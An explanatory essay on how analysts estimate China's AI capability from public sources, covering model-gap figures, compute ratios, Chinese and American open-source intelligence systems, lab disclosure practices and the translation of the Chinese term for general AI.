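# Estimating another country's AI capability from public sources

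## The question an outside analyst has to answer

Open-source intelligence is analysis of legally available public or commercial information, such as published papers, company accounts, satellite pictures, government tenders and products on public sale. Analysts have long used it to judge other countries' armies and economies, and they now use it to judge how good another country's artificial intelligence is. In the leading example, government testing centres, think tanks, research groups, newsrooms and AI companies in the United States and allied countries assess China's AI.

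Their estimate matters more than usual in late 2026. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for companies to improve their models more slowly, so that work on safety can keep up, without giving up the US lead. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the institute GovAI, quotes its warning that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead. A lead of three months and a lead of twelve therefore permit very different policies. President Trump called the push for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the US, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the US lose its edge, a remark that Qi (2026) relayed from Reuters in *US AI ‘slow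 down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Each of these positions assumes some figure for the lead. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

Export controls rest on the same judgement. The US restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Anthropic argues that computing power is the most important ingredient of advanced AI and that democracies have a substantial lead in it, though the company competes with Chinese labs and so has an interest in that conclusion. Amodei's outline of a pacing law, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), again pairs the slowdown with "holding the line on export controls". According to *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, Trump has kept the controls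 on the best chips but has been open to selling China others, such as Nvidia's H200. Whoever decides on such a sale needs to know how far behind Chinese labs are and how much of that gap comes from a lack of chips.

### Terms

The AI models at issue are very large sets of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts those numbers by passing text, code and other data through the model for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model for its users. Both use compute, the processing capacity that chips supply, so a lab short of chips has to do less of one to do more of the other.

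Chips differ in speed, so analysts need a common unit to add them up. The usual one is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of one Nvidia H100, about 2 quadrillion. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* lists Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT at 1 quadrillion, so each counts as about 0.5 H100e, and 100,000 of them count as about 50,000. The unit doesn't measure how well a chip works in practice. MERICS, a German institute for China studies, judged in *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* that Huawei's older 910B roughly matched Nvidia's A100 on paper, but that in practice Huawei's chips crashed often and developers hesitated to move their models onto them.

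The frontier means the most capable models at a given date, and anyone who uses the word should say whether it includes models that companies have built but not released. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as programming problems or science questions, with a scoring rule. Each benchmark covers only one area of ability, so the research group Epoch AI combines many of them into a single scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI).

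"Open source" has three meanings. In intelligence work, it describes information that is public or on sale. In software, it describes a program whose code anyone may read, change and reuse. In AI, people often use it for a model whose weights anyone can download, run and test, though the exact term is "open-weight". The developer of an open-weight model typically keeps the training code and data, as MERICS explains, so others can build on the model but cannot recreate it. Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases for a September 2026 report, and none of them supplies the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

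Open weights still help an outside analyst, who can test a private copy of the model that the developer can neither watch nor alter. If the company keeps the weights to itself, a tester can only send the model queries. Running a private copy does require hardware. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for running it lists 64 or more accelerator chips.

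### Five questions in one

"How far ahead is country X?" can refer to its best released model, its best unreleased model, how much compute it has, how widely its people and firms use AI, or how its armed forces use it. For China in 2026, the five answers differ.

Released models are the most visible part of a country's AI capability. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind.

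Whether labs have better models that they haven't released is a separate question. When the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, admirers compared it with Anthropic's Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, the Trump administration was then still debating how best to release two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so comparing only products on general sale overstated China's position. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the US lead because American labs often keep their best models in house for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China might quite possibly have very good private models too. The two-month figure is one writer's judgement, and Stamos did not point to an actual model, so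 this second answer is much less certain than the first.

Comparing two countries' compute gives a ratio, not a time lag. The Institute for Progress, a think tank whose work ChinaTalk builds on, estimates that the top US labs have about 16 times the compute of the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* uses a figure of 16 to compare the two countries, which is a different claim because a country's leading labs do not hold all of its chips.

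Sources disagree even about whether China or the United States is ahead in using AI. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister, said in October that China was many steps ahead in putting AI to work in the economy. A *Foreign Affairs* article, which Minval Politika's *Скрытое преимущество США в сфере ИИ* summarises in Russian, argues the opposite. It reports that American firms use cloud computing more than twice as often as Chinese ones, and that small Chinese hospitals that tried to adopt DeepSeek's model had no information systems to supply it with data. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, Mozilla found that seven of the ten models with the most traffic in August 2026 were Chinese-built. But those requests can come from any country, so they measure the use of Chinese models rather than the use of AI in China, which was Rudd's subject.

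Military use is the hardest area to assess from public sources. Axios reports that officials and lawmakers fear China will apply strong models to surveillance, cyber operations and battlefield decisions, but the nearest public evidence comes from tests of hacking skill, and it can be thin. CAISI based its preliminary cyber score for Kimi K3 on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and gave it a wider margin of error than other models' scores. Even a precise score would show only what a model can do when directed at a target, not whether an army has built it into any of its systems. A force that has trained for a year with an older model may be more dangerous than one with a newer model and less practice.

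Which answer matters depends on who is asking. An official who licenses chip exports needs the third. Someone weighing a slowdown needs the second above all, because labs use their internal models to help build the next ones. The US government's instructions to CAISI make some of these distinctions, listing the capabilities of adversaries' systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition as separate things to assess.

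### Inputs, outputs and intentions

Evidence on any of the five questions concerns inputs (chips, electricity, money, people), outputs (models, papers, products) or intentions (plans, targets, announcements). Most bad estimates come from mistaking one of these for another, and Qian's essay mostly lists such errors. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and more power can't make up for advanced chips that a lab doesn't have. People still cite the electricity as a reason China will win. Misreading plans is a worse error, which Qian describes as mistaking ambitions for achievements.

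Even when an input is relevant, an analyst can't be sure how much output it will produce. The Institute for Progress calculates from the sixteenfold difference in compute that US labs should lead by about 13 months, but released models show a lead of about half that. The institute attributes the discrepancy to distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Whether or not that explanation is right, an analyst who had counted only chips would have estimated that Chinese models were about twice as far behind as they are in tests.

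A single document can mix the types. CAISI's (2026) assessment of GLM-5.2 includes Z.ai's self-reported test results, its 2025 revenue ($105 million) and its stock market value ($65 billion in mid-July, about ten times its value when it listed in January). The revenue is an input because it can buy chips and staff. The test results are the seller's own account of an output. The market value reflects what investors expect, and it would be a mistake to count it as evidence of how good the model is.

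| Evidence | What it shows directly | What the analyst must infer | Age on arrival | Who could have shaped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests of a released model | Scores on the chosen tasks | Skill at real work; what the lab still holds back | Weeks to months after training ends | The developer, by training towards known tests; the tester, by the choice of tests |
| Papers and model documentation | Methods and scores that the lab chose to print | What it left out; whether its best model uses the same methods | Often months after the work | The lab, and any official who must approve publication |
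| Company filings | Revenue, spending and debts over a past period | The share that went to AI, and what it bought | Up to several months after the period closes | The company, within the limits that auditors and securities law set |
| Satellite images | Buildings, cooling plant, power lines | Which chips are inside, and whether they run | Days to weeks after the picture | The site's owner, by concealment; the image seller, by what it withholds |
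| Procurement notices | What an agency asked for, and sometimes the price | Delivery, installation and use | Often earlier than the purchase | The agency, which also decides what to keep secret |
| Usage counts | Traffic or revenue on one platform | Use everywhere else | Weeks to a year | The platform; developers who give access away |
| Official plans and statements | What a government wants others to hear | Funding, execution, results | New on the day, but about years to come | The government, for audiences at home and abroad |

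The age of a figure is easy to overlook. The Linux Foundation reported that closed providers took 96% of the money spent on models through OpenRouter, and news reports in September 2026 set that figure beside the marketplace's August traffic. But the spending figure covers May to September 2025, so the two figures don't show that Chinese models were popular and earning little at the same time, though a hurried reader will think they do.

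### Writing a question that has an answer

Evidence can settle a question only if the question specifies a quantity, a date, a population of models and a unit. Headlines from the second half of 2026 show the problems caused by omitting one of these.

A claim about a country's AI capability needs a date because rankings change quickly. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July on the index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, but newer American models had pushed it to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The claim "China has the third-best model" therefore stopped being true within about two months. A claim also needs to specify what was measured. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said that Kimi K3 had "all but erased" the US lead, but cited a test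 of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a web page.

A change in the population a figure covers is harder to notice. Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared the best open-weight model with closed ones on hacking skill. Tom's Hardware reported the result as a six-to-seven-month gap "in intelligence", though the passage did mention cybersecurity. Quoting that sentence alone turns a finding about one skill into a finding about AI in general, where Epoch AI puts the gap for open-weight models since January 2026 at four months.

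In October, Bloomberg Intelligence announced that Chinese models trailed American ones by only 3%. The figure, reported in Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, comes from the LiveBench benchmark, on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. On the Artificial Analysis index in November, the best public American model had 65 points and the best Chinese one 47, which is 28% lower. Both calculations are correct, but a percentage gap in test scores doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in ability, and it shrinks as the leaders approach the top of the scale. Gaps in points are also hard to compare over time. On 1 September the best open-weight model was only three points behind the leader on that index, but Artificial Analysis has since changed its set of tests, so the growth to 18 points is due partly to the new tests and partly to new American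 models.

Suppose, then, that a legislator asks, "How far ahead of China are we in AI?" A usable version runs:

> How many months before 30 November 2026 did a US company first release a model that scored at least as high on the Epoch Capabilities Index as the best model any company based in mainland China had released by that date?

The analyst is estimating a backward-looking gap, the time since the leader had what the follower has now. This may not equal the forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The estimate covers released models, and the analyst should define "released" as open to any paying customer or free to download, or else people will argue over whether a trial with selected clients counts. The analyst measures the gap in months on a named scale. Because Epoch AI can revise its scores, the question should also specify the day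 on which the analyst reads them.

The question also needs a rule for near-ties. In Epoch AI's data for late 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3 (margin of error 139.8 to 153.2) and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.1 (142.8 to 147.0). These scores are too close to show which model was better. The rule can be to use the central score, or to calculate the gap for both models and report the range.

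A legislator considering a slowdown also needs an answer to a second question, which is the same as the first except that "finished training" replaces "released" in both places. No public test can settle it, so the analyst can give only a range and a probability. The analyst should report this estimate separately from the first answer, so that the legislator doesn't assume it is as reliable as the tested figure.

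## What China learns about American AI research, and the reverse

Analysts can answer the legislator's questions only with what they can find and read, and China's analysts are better prepared to do both. China's government has paid people to follow foreign science since the 1950s, and Chinese AI researchers generally read English. American agencies long treated public material as background to secret reporting, and few Western AI researchers read Chinese. But Chinese labs give away many of their models and explain how they built them, while the leading American labs rarely do either. An analyst in Washington can therefore know a great deal about a Chinese model but very little about the ministry, army unit or factory that uses it.

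### How China follows foreign science

The Chinese system goes back to a twelve-year plan that the government launched in 1956 to overcome the country's scientific and economic backwardness. According to a Hungarian summary, *A tudományos és műszaki tájékoztatás jelenlegi helyzete és jövő kilátásai Kínában*, the plan provided for an Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China (ISTIC), whose duties ranged from buying sources to supplying users with information. After the first national conference on scientific and technical information in 1958, the ministries set up their own information bodies. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, dates the statutes behind the system to 1958 and writes that it supported China's development of nuclear weapons. China's State Scientific and Technological Commission described the network in its first white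 paper in 1986. The translated chapter, *Scientific and Technological Information Activity in China*, puts ISTIC at the core, working with 33 institutes under individual ministries.

CSET estimates that some 100,000 people now work in the system. *Establishing a new open-source National Science and Technology Analysis Center*, a memo by Chhabra, Hannas and colleagues that CSET also published, gives a lower figure of "more than 60,000". Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since the 100,000 includes field operatives and the 60,000 covers only collectors and analysts. Both figures cover all of science and technology, so neither is an estimate of how many people follow AI.

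The Chinese name for this work uses the word *qingbao*, which means both "information" and "intelligence", according to a translator's note at the front of Huo and Wang's handbook, *Sources and Techniques of Obtaining National Defense Science and Technology Intelligence* (1991). The word covers the work of both a librarian who indexes foreign journals and an officer who studies foreign missiles. CSET suggests that this may be why Chinese officials respect open sources more than American officials do. A plainer explanation is that China was a poor country with few laboratories, so it had a great deal to gain from reading what others had published.

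Analysts can use published descriptions of the system to reconstruct roughly how a foreign paper reaches a decision-maker. Suppose an American university group posts a paper on a cheaper way to train AI models.

1. Officials have already decided what to look for. Hannas and Chang (2019), in *China’s Access to Foreign AI Technology*, trace orders to focus on a class of technologies from the State Council, China's cabinet, down through the ministries. Collectors also study what their own users need, a subject to which Huo and Wang give a chapter.
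2. Somebody notices the paper. It may be a reader at ISTIC or at its military counterpart, the China Defense Science and Technology Information Center. It may also be a talent spotter attached to a laboratory, or a science diplomat at an embassy.
3. Staff record the paper and pass it to analysts who know the field. They judge whether the method is new and whether a Chinese group could use it.
4. An analyst writes it up for what *Sources and Techniques*, the same handbook, terms "intelligence consumers". These can be officials, weapons designers or engineers. CSET reports that the system puts a premium on metrics and on contact with these customers, so their reactions can affect what collectors look for next.

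Not every paper passes smoothly through all four steps. Hannas and Chang describe much of China's wider apparatus for acquiring technology as disorganised and duplicative, although they count open-source procurement among its better-organised parts. They also write that outsiders can't normally trace the collection of technology for a favoured project back to the office that asked for it.

Fedasiuk, Weinstein and Puglisi (2021), in *China's Foreign Technology Wish List*, found Chinese science diplomats in embassies and consulates across 52 countries, where they watch for breakthroughs and look for investments that Chinese firms could make. The researchers analysed 642 of the diplomats' reports from 2015 to 2020, which is a yearly average of about 107, or two per country. They also write that the diplomats file hundreds of reports every year, so the 642 are probably only part of the total.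 Recorded Future (2023), a security company that sells intelligence services, found that the Chinese army increasingly buys open-source research and databases from private Chinese firms, state enterprises and universities.

Hannas and Chang argue that the state's collection of foreign research matters a lot for AI, because algorithms are abstract and China gains most by picking them up early. But while a 1950s ministry needed an institute to buy foreign journals, an engineer at DeepSeek can read an American preprint on the day it appears. For published AI research, the state's collectors may therefore add little to what the labs' own staff already know. They are more likely to be useful for gathering information that isn't online, such as what people say at conferences, or for explaining papers to generals and ministers.

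Most of the evidence on this subject is American, and a small group of researchers produced much of it. William Hannas co-wrote both the 2019 study and the memo with the 60,000 figure. Anna Puglisi co-wrote the memo and the study of science diplomats, and commented on a draft of the 2019 study. These researchers work from Chinese documents and know them well, but they also want the US government to build its own monitoring centre, and evidence of a formidable Chinese system strengthens their case. An analyst who finds the same claim in three of their publications should count it as roughly one source.

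The Chinese accounts are less admiring. In *A Brief History of the Development of Collection Work*, the second chapter of their handbook, Huo and Wang complain that the field's technology has advanced far beyond its theory, which leaves practitioners without guidance. They write as insiders, but their account is 35 years old and predates the web. The 1986 white paper is official but even older, so neither source can establish how well the system works today.

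### How the United States follows Chinese science

From 1974 to 2013 anyone could subscribe to translations of foreign news from the CIA's Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which became the Open Source Center in 2004. The service covered far more than politics. Cheng (2020), in *China, Open-Source Information, and Transparency*, recalls translations of scientific and technical reports, articles on economic policy and synopses of Chinese television programmes. The Center for Research Libraries' *World News Connection* (2024) describes a surviving archive of 856,013 items from 1995 to 2013, or about 45,000 a year for all countries together.

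The CIA ended public access to its translated news reports on 31 December 2013 (Federation of American Scientists, *CIA Cuts Off Public Access to Its Translated News Reports*, 2014). By 2020, Cheng writes, readers could reach the material only on computers approved by the US government. Officials may still translate as much as before, but the university researchers, reporters and think tank analysts who write most public assessments of Chinese AI can't see the results.

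American agencies also gave public material a lower rank. According to CSET, open sources "enable" classified reporting in the United States, whereas in China they are the first resort. Chhabra and colleagues add that the legal authorities under which US intelligence agencies operate inhibit analysis that compares foreign capabilities with American ones. An agency in that position can describe Chinese AI but is badly placed to estimate the gap between Chinese and American AI.

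CIA director John Ratcliffe told the House in 2025 that open-source material was the most cited in the President's Daily Brief, according to Safehouse Briefing's *OSINT Keeps Expanding. Washington Is Still Catching Up* (2026). The earlier view that open sources play only a supporting role now seems outdated, at least in intelligence prepared for the president. But citations show only that analysts use the material, not how well agencies collect it or whether anyone tracks Chinese laboratories in particular.

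### What became of the reforms

Chhabra and colleagues proposed a National Science and Technology Analysis Center. It would be an independent body outside the intelligence community, like the National Science Foundation, so that it could share its findings freely. It would collect and analyse public information on science worldwide, help the government choose research to fund, and look for unwanted transfers of technology. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, similarly recommended a dedicated open-source body and a separate centre for economic and technological intelligence.

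The government has not built the centre. Hannas was still asking for it in October 2023, when he described it to The Washington Times (2023). The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, promises "ongoing, iterative, and forward-looking assessments" of emerging technologies, but the passage does not assign them to a new institution.

Members of Congress have also tried to restore public translation. Dawn's *US congressmen reach back into Cold War armoury to counter China* reported that a bipartisan group introduced a bill in 2021 for an Open Translation and Analysis Center, modelled on the old CIA service, with $80 million a year through 2026. By comparison, the administration's request for the National Intelligence Program in fiscal 2027 is $81.9 billion, about a thousand times as much. The sponsors tried again in 2024. Han, writing for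 the South China Morning Post, quotes Representative Joaquin Castro as saying that the United States can't let competitors "know more about us than we know about them". *Baldwin and Gallagher Push to Create Program to Boost Research Into China*, from Senator Baldwin's office, says that the only well-funded translators of such material work for the intelligence agencies, and that the public can't easily obtain their work.

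Reform inside the agencies has also been slow. The House included major changes to open-source intelligence in its fiscal 2026 intelligence bill, but negotiators left them out of the final version, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). The House Intelligence Committee (2026) tried again in July with a bill that would require agencies to report their open-source spending and staffing and to look for ways to share results and avoid duplication. Safehouse Briefing points out that the bill would leave money, staff and authority where they are. No agency has open sources as its main job, the way the National Security Agency has signals intelligence and the CIA has human intelligence.

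The Senate has shown less interest. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has eleven sections on AI, none of which deals with open-source collection. Another section would repeal the intelligence community's Foreign Languages Program. Repealing the programme's legal basis doesn't mean dismissing its linguists, but the bill shows little sign of an effort to read more Chinese sources.

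Congress has been more willing to pay for specific answers. It gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, $10 million in fiscal 2026 to test China's frontier models and estimate the gap with American ones, according to The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *China AI Power Report Act* (2025), a bill introduced that November, would require the Commerce Department to report annually on China's advanced AI. The U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), drafted that August, would require the first report within 180 days and annual reports for three years after it. The Heritage Foundation's *America Needs a “China Tech Power Report”* had asked for a similar public report, modeled on the Pentagon's annual report on China's military.

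A yearly report and a testing budget are useful, but they don't replace a service that reads widely every day. Testers can measure a model once it is out, but only someone already reading Chinese tenders, theses and provincial plans can notice a programme that nobody has thought to ask about.

### Do Chinese researchers read more of the West than the West reads of them?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has translated Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter *ChinAI* since 2018. He justifies the translations by arguing that Chinese researchers read English-language work while few Western researchers read Chinese. The evidence for these two claims is uneven.

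The best recent evidence on how Chinese audiences read Western work on AI is AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), by a fellow at GovAI. It draws on 61 mainland Chinese sources that discuss four American essays on advanced AI. The popular WeChat account AI Era summarized one of them, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, the day after it came out in January 2026. That essay and *AI 2027*, a scenario of a race to superintelligence, each drew more than 20 Chinese articles. Two earlier essays, *Situational Awareness* and *Superintelligence Strategy*, drew 13 and six. Discussion threads about Amodei's essay on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, had nearly 280,000 views, and the article estimates that more than a million people read about the essay in all.

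Those readers did not always learn what the essays argued. All four essays discuss competition between the United States and China at length, but only about 26 of the 61 Chinese sources (43%) mention it. For Amodei's essay, the share was 18%. A financial news service translated nearly all of that essay but omitted the paragraph that named the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. The author thinks individual editors made most of these cuts, since the originals remain freely accessible in China and some sources discuss the rivalry openly.

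The study supports the first half of Ding's claim, with some qualifications. View counts can overstate the number of readers, because one person can open a thread several times. The four essays were also among the most discussed of their kind, and a less famous piece may get no Chinese coverage. The author also didn't count how many Americans read comparable Chinese essays. But Chinese specialists don't depend on WeChat summaries, and for technical papers in English the claim is hard to doubt.

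The language barrier for Western readers of Chinese AI research has weakened. When Ding began his newsletter, a Western researcher who knew no Chinese needed a human translator. By 2026, any leading chatbot could translate a Chinese article into readable English in seconds. The translations still contain errors, but these seldom stop people from reading Chinese sources. Chinese labs also write their main technical reports in English, so language was never much of a problem for an American engineer who wanted to know how DeepSeek trained a model.

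Machine translation now removes the language barrier for anyone who has a document, but an analyst still has to know that a provincial computing plan exists, which office issued it and which Chinese words will find it. Cheng's example is provincial statistics and the reports of state-owned companies, which are often more informative than national figures, and many of which exist only in Chinese. Ding's asymmetry has probably almost disappeared for research papers and shrunk much less for policy, business and military writing, although nobody has measured it well enough to quantify either change.

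### Chinese sources that have become harder to reach

Translation doesn't help when a foreign reader can't open the document. Chinese authorities were already withdrawing material before 2022. Cheng describes documents that disappeared from the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the country's main academic database, and statistics that nobody could compare from year to year because their definitions had changed.

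Tighter limits followed in September 2022, when new rules on sending data abroad took effect. In the spring of 2023 CNKI suspended many foreign subscribers' access to dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. Wind, which sells financial and company data, declined to renew some foreign subscriptions, and services that look up company registrations, such as Qichacha, stopped working for many users outside the mainland. Some government sites block connections from foreign addresses, which can keep analysts abroad from reading tenders that are public in China. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2023 that studies by American think tanks, including CSET's, had helped prompt the restrictions. If that is right, open-source analysts who cite a source so that others can check their work may also lead the authorities to close it.

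Foreign researchers can still use many Chinese sources despite the limits. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a February 2026 study by CSET researchers, examines thousands of tenders that the Chinese army issued in 2023 and 2024, after the new rules took effect. CSET still translates Chinese industrial policies, and the AI Frontiers study drew easily on WeChat posts and Zhihu threads. News, official plans and the labs' own publications remain fairly easy to get. Theses, company records and some tenders are harder, and access can vary by subscriber or change without notice. Army doctrine is harder still. An article in War on the Rocks blames much of this on the Chinese military, but also urges Washington to reopen its own translations.

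An analyst who finds a gap in the record should first check whether access to the record has changed. Suppose a search finds 40 theses on military uses of language models from 2022 and ten from 2024. Analysts often mistake such a drop for a fall in Chinese interest. To check, the analyst should run the same search on a harmless subject, such as bridge design. If those theses have also fallen by about three-quarters, access has probably changed, and the analyst can't infer anything about interest in military AI from the search. If they haven't, interest may have fallen, or a censor may have removed only the sensitive theses.

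The United States restricts some open sources too. At Washington's request, the American company Planet Labs withheld recent satellite images of Iran during the 2026 war, as Safehouse Briefing describes, while the Chinese company MizarVision was posting pictures of US forces in the Gulf. The House intelligence bill would also enforce limits on what imagery government contractors may show the public. Still, a Chinese analyst can usually download American company filings, court records or budget documents from a government website, which is more convenient than anything available to American analysts of China.

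### What the labs disclose about their models

American researchers, however, can learn more about Chinese models than Chinese researchers can about American ones. When DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, it published the weights and a technical report. According to the report, the model has 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion to process each token (a word or part of a word). DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for 2.788 million chip-hours.

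An outsider can do a good deal with these figures. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so the total is about

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Dividing the chip-hours by the number of chips gives about 1,360 hours, or 57 days. Anyone can confirm the parameter count from the weights, but the token count and chip-hours come only from DeepSeek. The report also doesn't cover every experiment before the final run.

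Nobody could have done the same for OpenAI's GPT-4. The company withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and the make-up of its data from its March 2023 report, citing competition and safety. The leading American labs have mostly followed that practice since. They publish long documents on how their models behave in safety tests, from which a Chinese reader can learn a lot about what a model can do but very little about how to build it. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China, so even ordinary testing there requires a workaround. Chinese labs evidently find one, since the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

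Openness about AI models varies more between companies than between countries. Meta published the weights of its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 along with a detailed account of its training. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, keeps the main models behind its Doubao chatbot closed. An analyst who studies only the Chinese models that are free to download will miss some of the country's strongest developers.

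People disagree about why so many Chinese labs release their models openly, and the reason affects how long the openness will last. The House Homeland Security Committee sees a deliberate state strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese models. Another explanation is commercial, since a lab with few chips and little name recognition abroad can win users by letting them run its model on their own hardware. The committee's own findings fit this explanation, because it attributes American adoption to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to the frontier. Washington has not made openness a priority. The White House strategy lists AI among its critical technologies, but The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* reports that the 24-page document never mentions open weights.

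The committee also finds that a "monetization phase has begun". Alibaba is the clearest case of a lab closing some of its models. It gives away many of its Qwen models, but it has sold Qwen3-Max only as a service since September 2025, and in January 2026 it launched a reasoning version on the same terms. By contrast, Moonshot released Kimi K3, whose weights anyone could download in the summer of 2026. A developer can earn money from a model that large without closing it, because most customers lack the hardware to run it and will pay somebody to run it for them. Describing Chinese labs as a group as either open or closing is therefore too coarse, and an analyst should record, for each release, whether the developer published the weights, a technical report, both or neither.

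### Which imbalance matters for which question

For the legislator's question about released models, the openness of Chinese labs matters most, and it favours the Americans. American testers can download the models and test them without reading Chinese or having access to closed databases. If Alibaba's approach spreads, they will lose much of that advantage.

An official who licenses chip exports has less to go on. A technical report may give the number of chips used for one training run, but a lab's total stock appears, if anywhere, in company accounts, tenders and local construction notices. Most of these are in Chinese, and many are in the kinds of databases that have become harder to access. Anyone studying how hospitals, factories or army units use AI has the same problem. When the American government reads Chinese sources only behind its own firewall and shares little of what it finds,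 it seriously harms outside analysis of these questions.

Neither government's analysts can learn much about unreleased models from the public record. Chinese labs are open about a model only from the day they release it, and outsiders can see no more of their in-house work than of American labs'. The difference in languages hardly matters here because there is so little to read. If American companies did agree to slow down, Chinese officials would find it harder to check from outside than American officials would find a Chinese slowdown, because the leading American labs don't publish the training details that would show whether they had slowed.

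## Finding and reading the sources

Researchers studying how a Chinese ministry, army unit or factory uses AI have to rely on documents written for other readers. An army unit writes a tender to attract suppliers, and a company writes an annual report for its shareholders. These documents can support firm conclusions, but usually narrower ones than those in news headlines.

### From an English quotation to the Chinese text

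An analyst often first encounters a Chinese document through a short quotation in English. In March 2026, for example, Western commentators picked out half a sentence about exploring paths to "general artificial intelligence" from China's new five-year plan. An analyst can turn such a quotation into usable evidence in six steps.

1. Find the original. The opening post of *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gives the Chinese sentence and a link. The link leads to the website of China's prosecution service, which republished the plan but did not write it. Pages like this can vanish, so the analyst should save a copy. CSET's translators do so: their English version of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a state news report on a meeting of party leaders about AI, has the address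 of an archived original and the translator's name.
2. Identify the issuing body and its rank. China's legislature approves the five-year plan. The cabinet issues documents such as the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, and a city government's measures apply only in that city. One participant in the LessWrong thread argued that the five-year plan will commit more resources than the State Council's 2017 AI plan did, because provincial leaders' promotions usually depend on it. That is plausible, but an analyst would want a better source than a forum comment.
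3. Date it, and keep the event, the publication and the translation apart. For the party leaders' meeting these fell on 25, 26 and 28 April 2025.
4. Ask whom the author was addressing. A buyer who wants bids has a reason to be specific, while a company that wants investors has a reason to boast.
5. Translate the key terms and keep the Chinese beside them. Published translations help, but they contain mistakes. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) of the State Council's AI plan first had "Next Generation" in the title, which an editor later changed to "New Generation". Wei Dai, commenting on fortyeridania's *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (2017), found errors in an English version of the same plan and retranslated part of it.
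6. Look for a second source that doesn't depend on the first. Another article quoting the five-year plan adds nothing, but a budget or a ministry's follow-up document would.

### A term that may or may not mean AGI

Most of the meaning of the half-sentence in the five-year plan depends on how it is translated. The Chinese is 探索通用人工智能发展路径, and the dispute is over the six characters 通用人工智能. The first two, *tongyong*, mean "general-purpose" or "in general use", and the last four are the ordinary Chinese for "artificial intelligence". Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, lists three English versions of the whole term: "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), "general artificial intelligence" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

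English speakers typically use AGI for a machine that could do any intellectual task a human can. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society chose that translation in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan. An American official who reads it may conclude that the Chinese state is looking for a route to human-level AI and has joined a race. If the translator instead writes "general-purpose AI", the official sees ordinary industrial policy that supports systems able to do many different tasks, as any chatbot already does.

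The choice of translation also affects claims about what is new. The consultancy Trivium China, in *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, called the sentence the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. But the 2017 plan contains the same six characters, in a phrase that China Brief (2025) translates as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". Trivium's claim is true only if one translates the characters as "AGI" in the 2026 text and as something else in the 2017 plan.

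Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *China's Advanced AI Research*, prefer the translation "general AI". They argue that the Chinese term puts "general" before "artificial intelligence", not before "intelligence" alone. This is weak evidence, since Chinese writers use the same term to translate the English "AGI". Their better argument is that in the hundreds of Chinese documents they examined, the term referred to a search for more broadly capable AI, whether below, at or above the human level.

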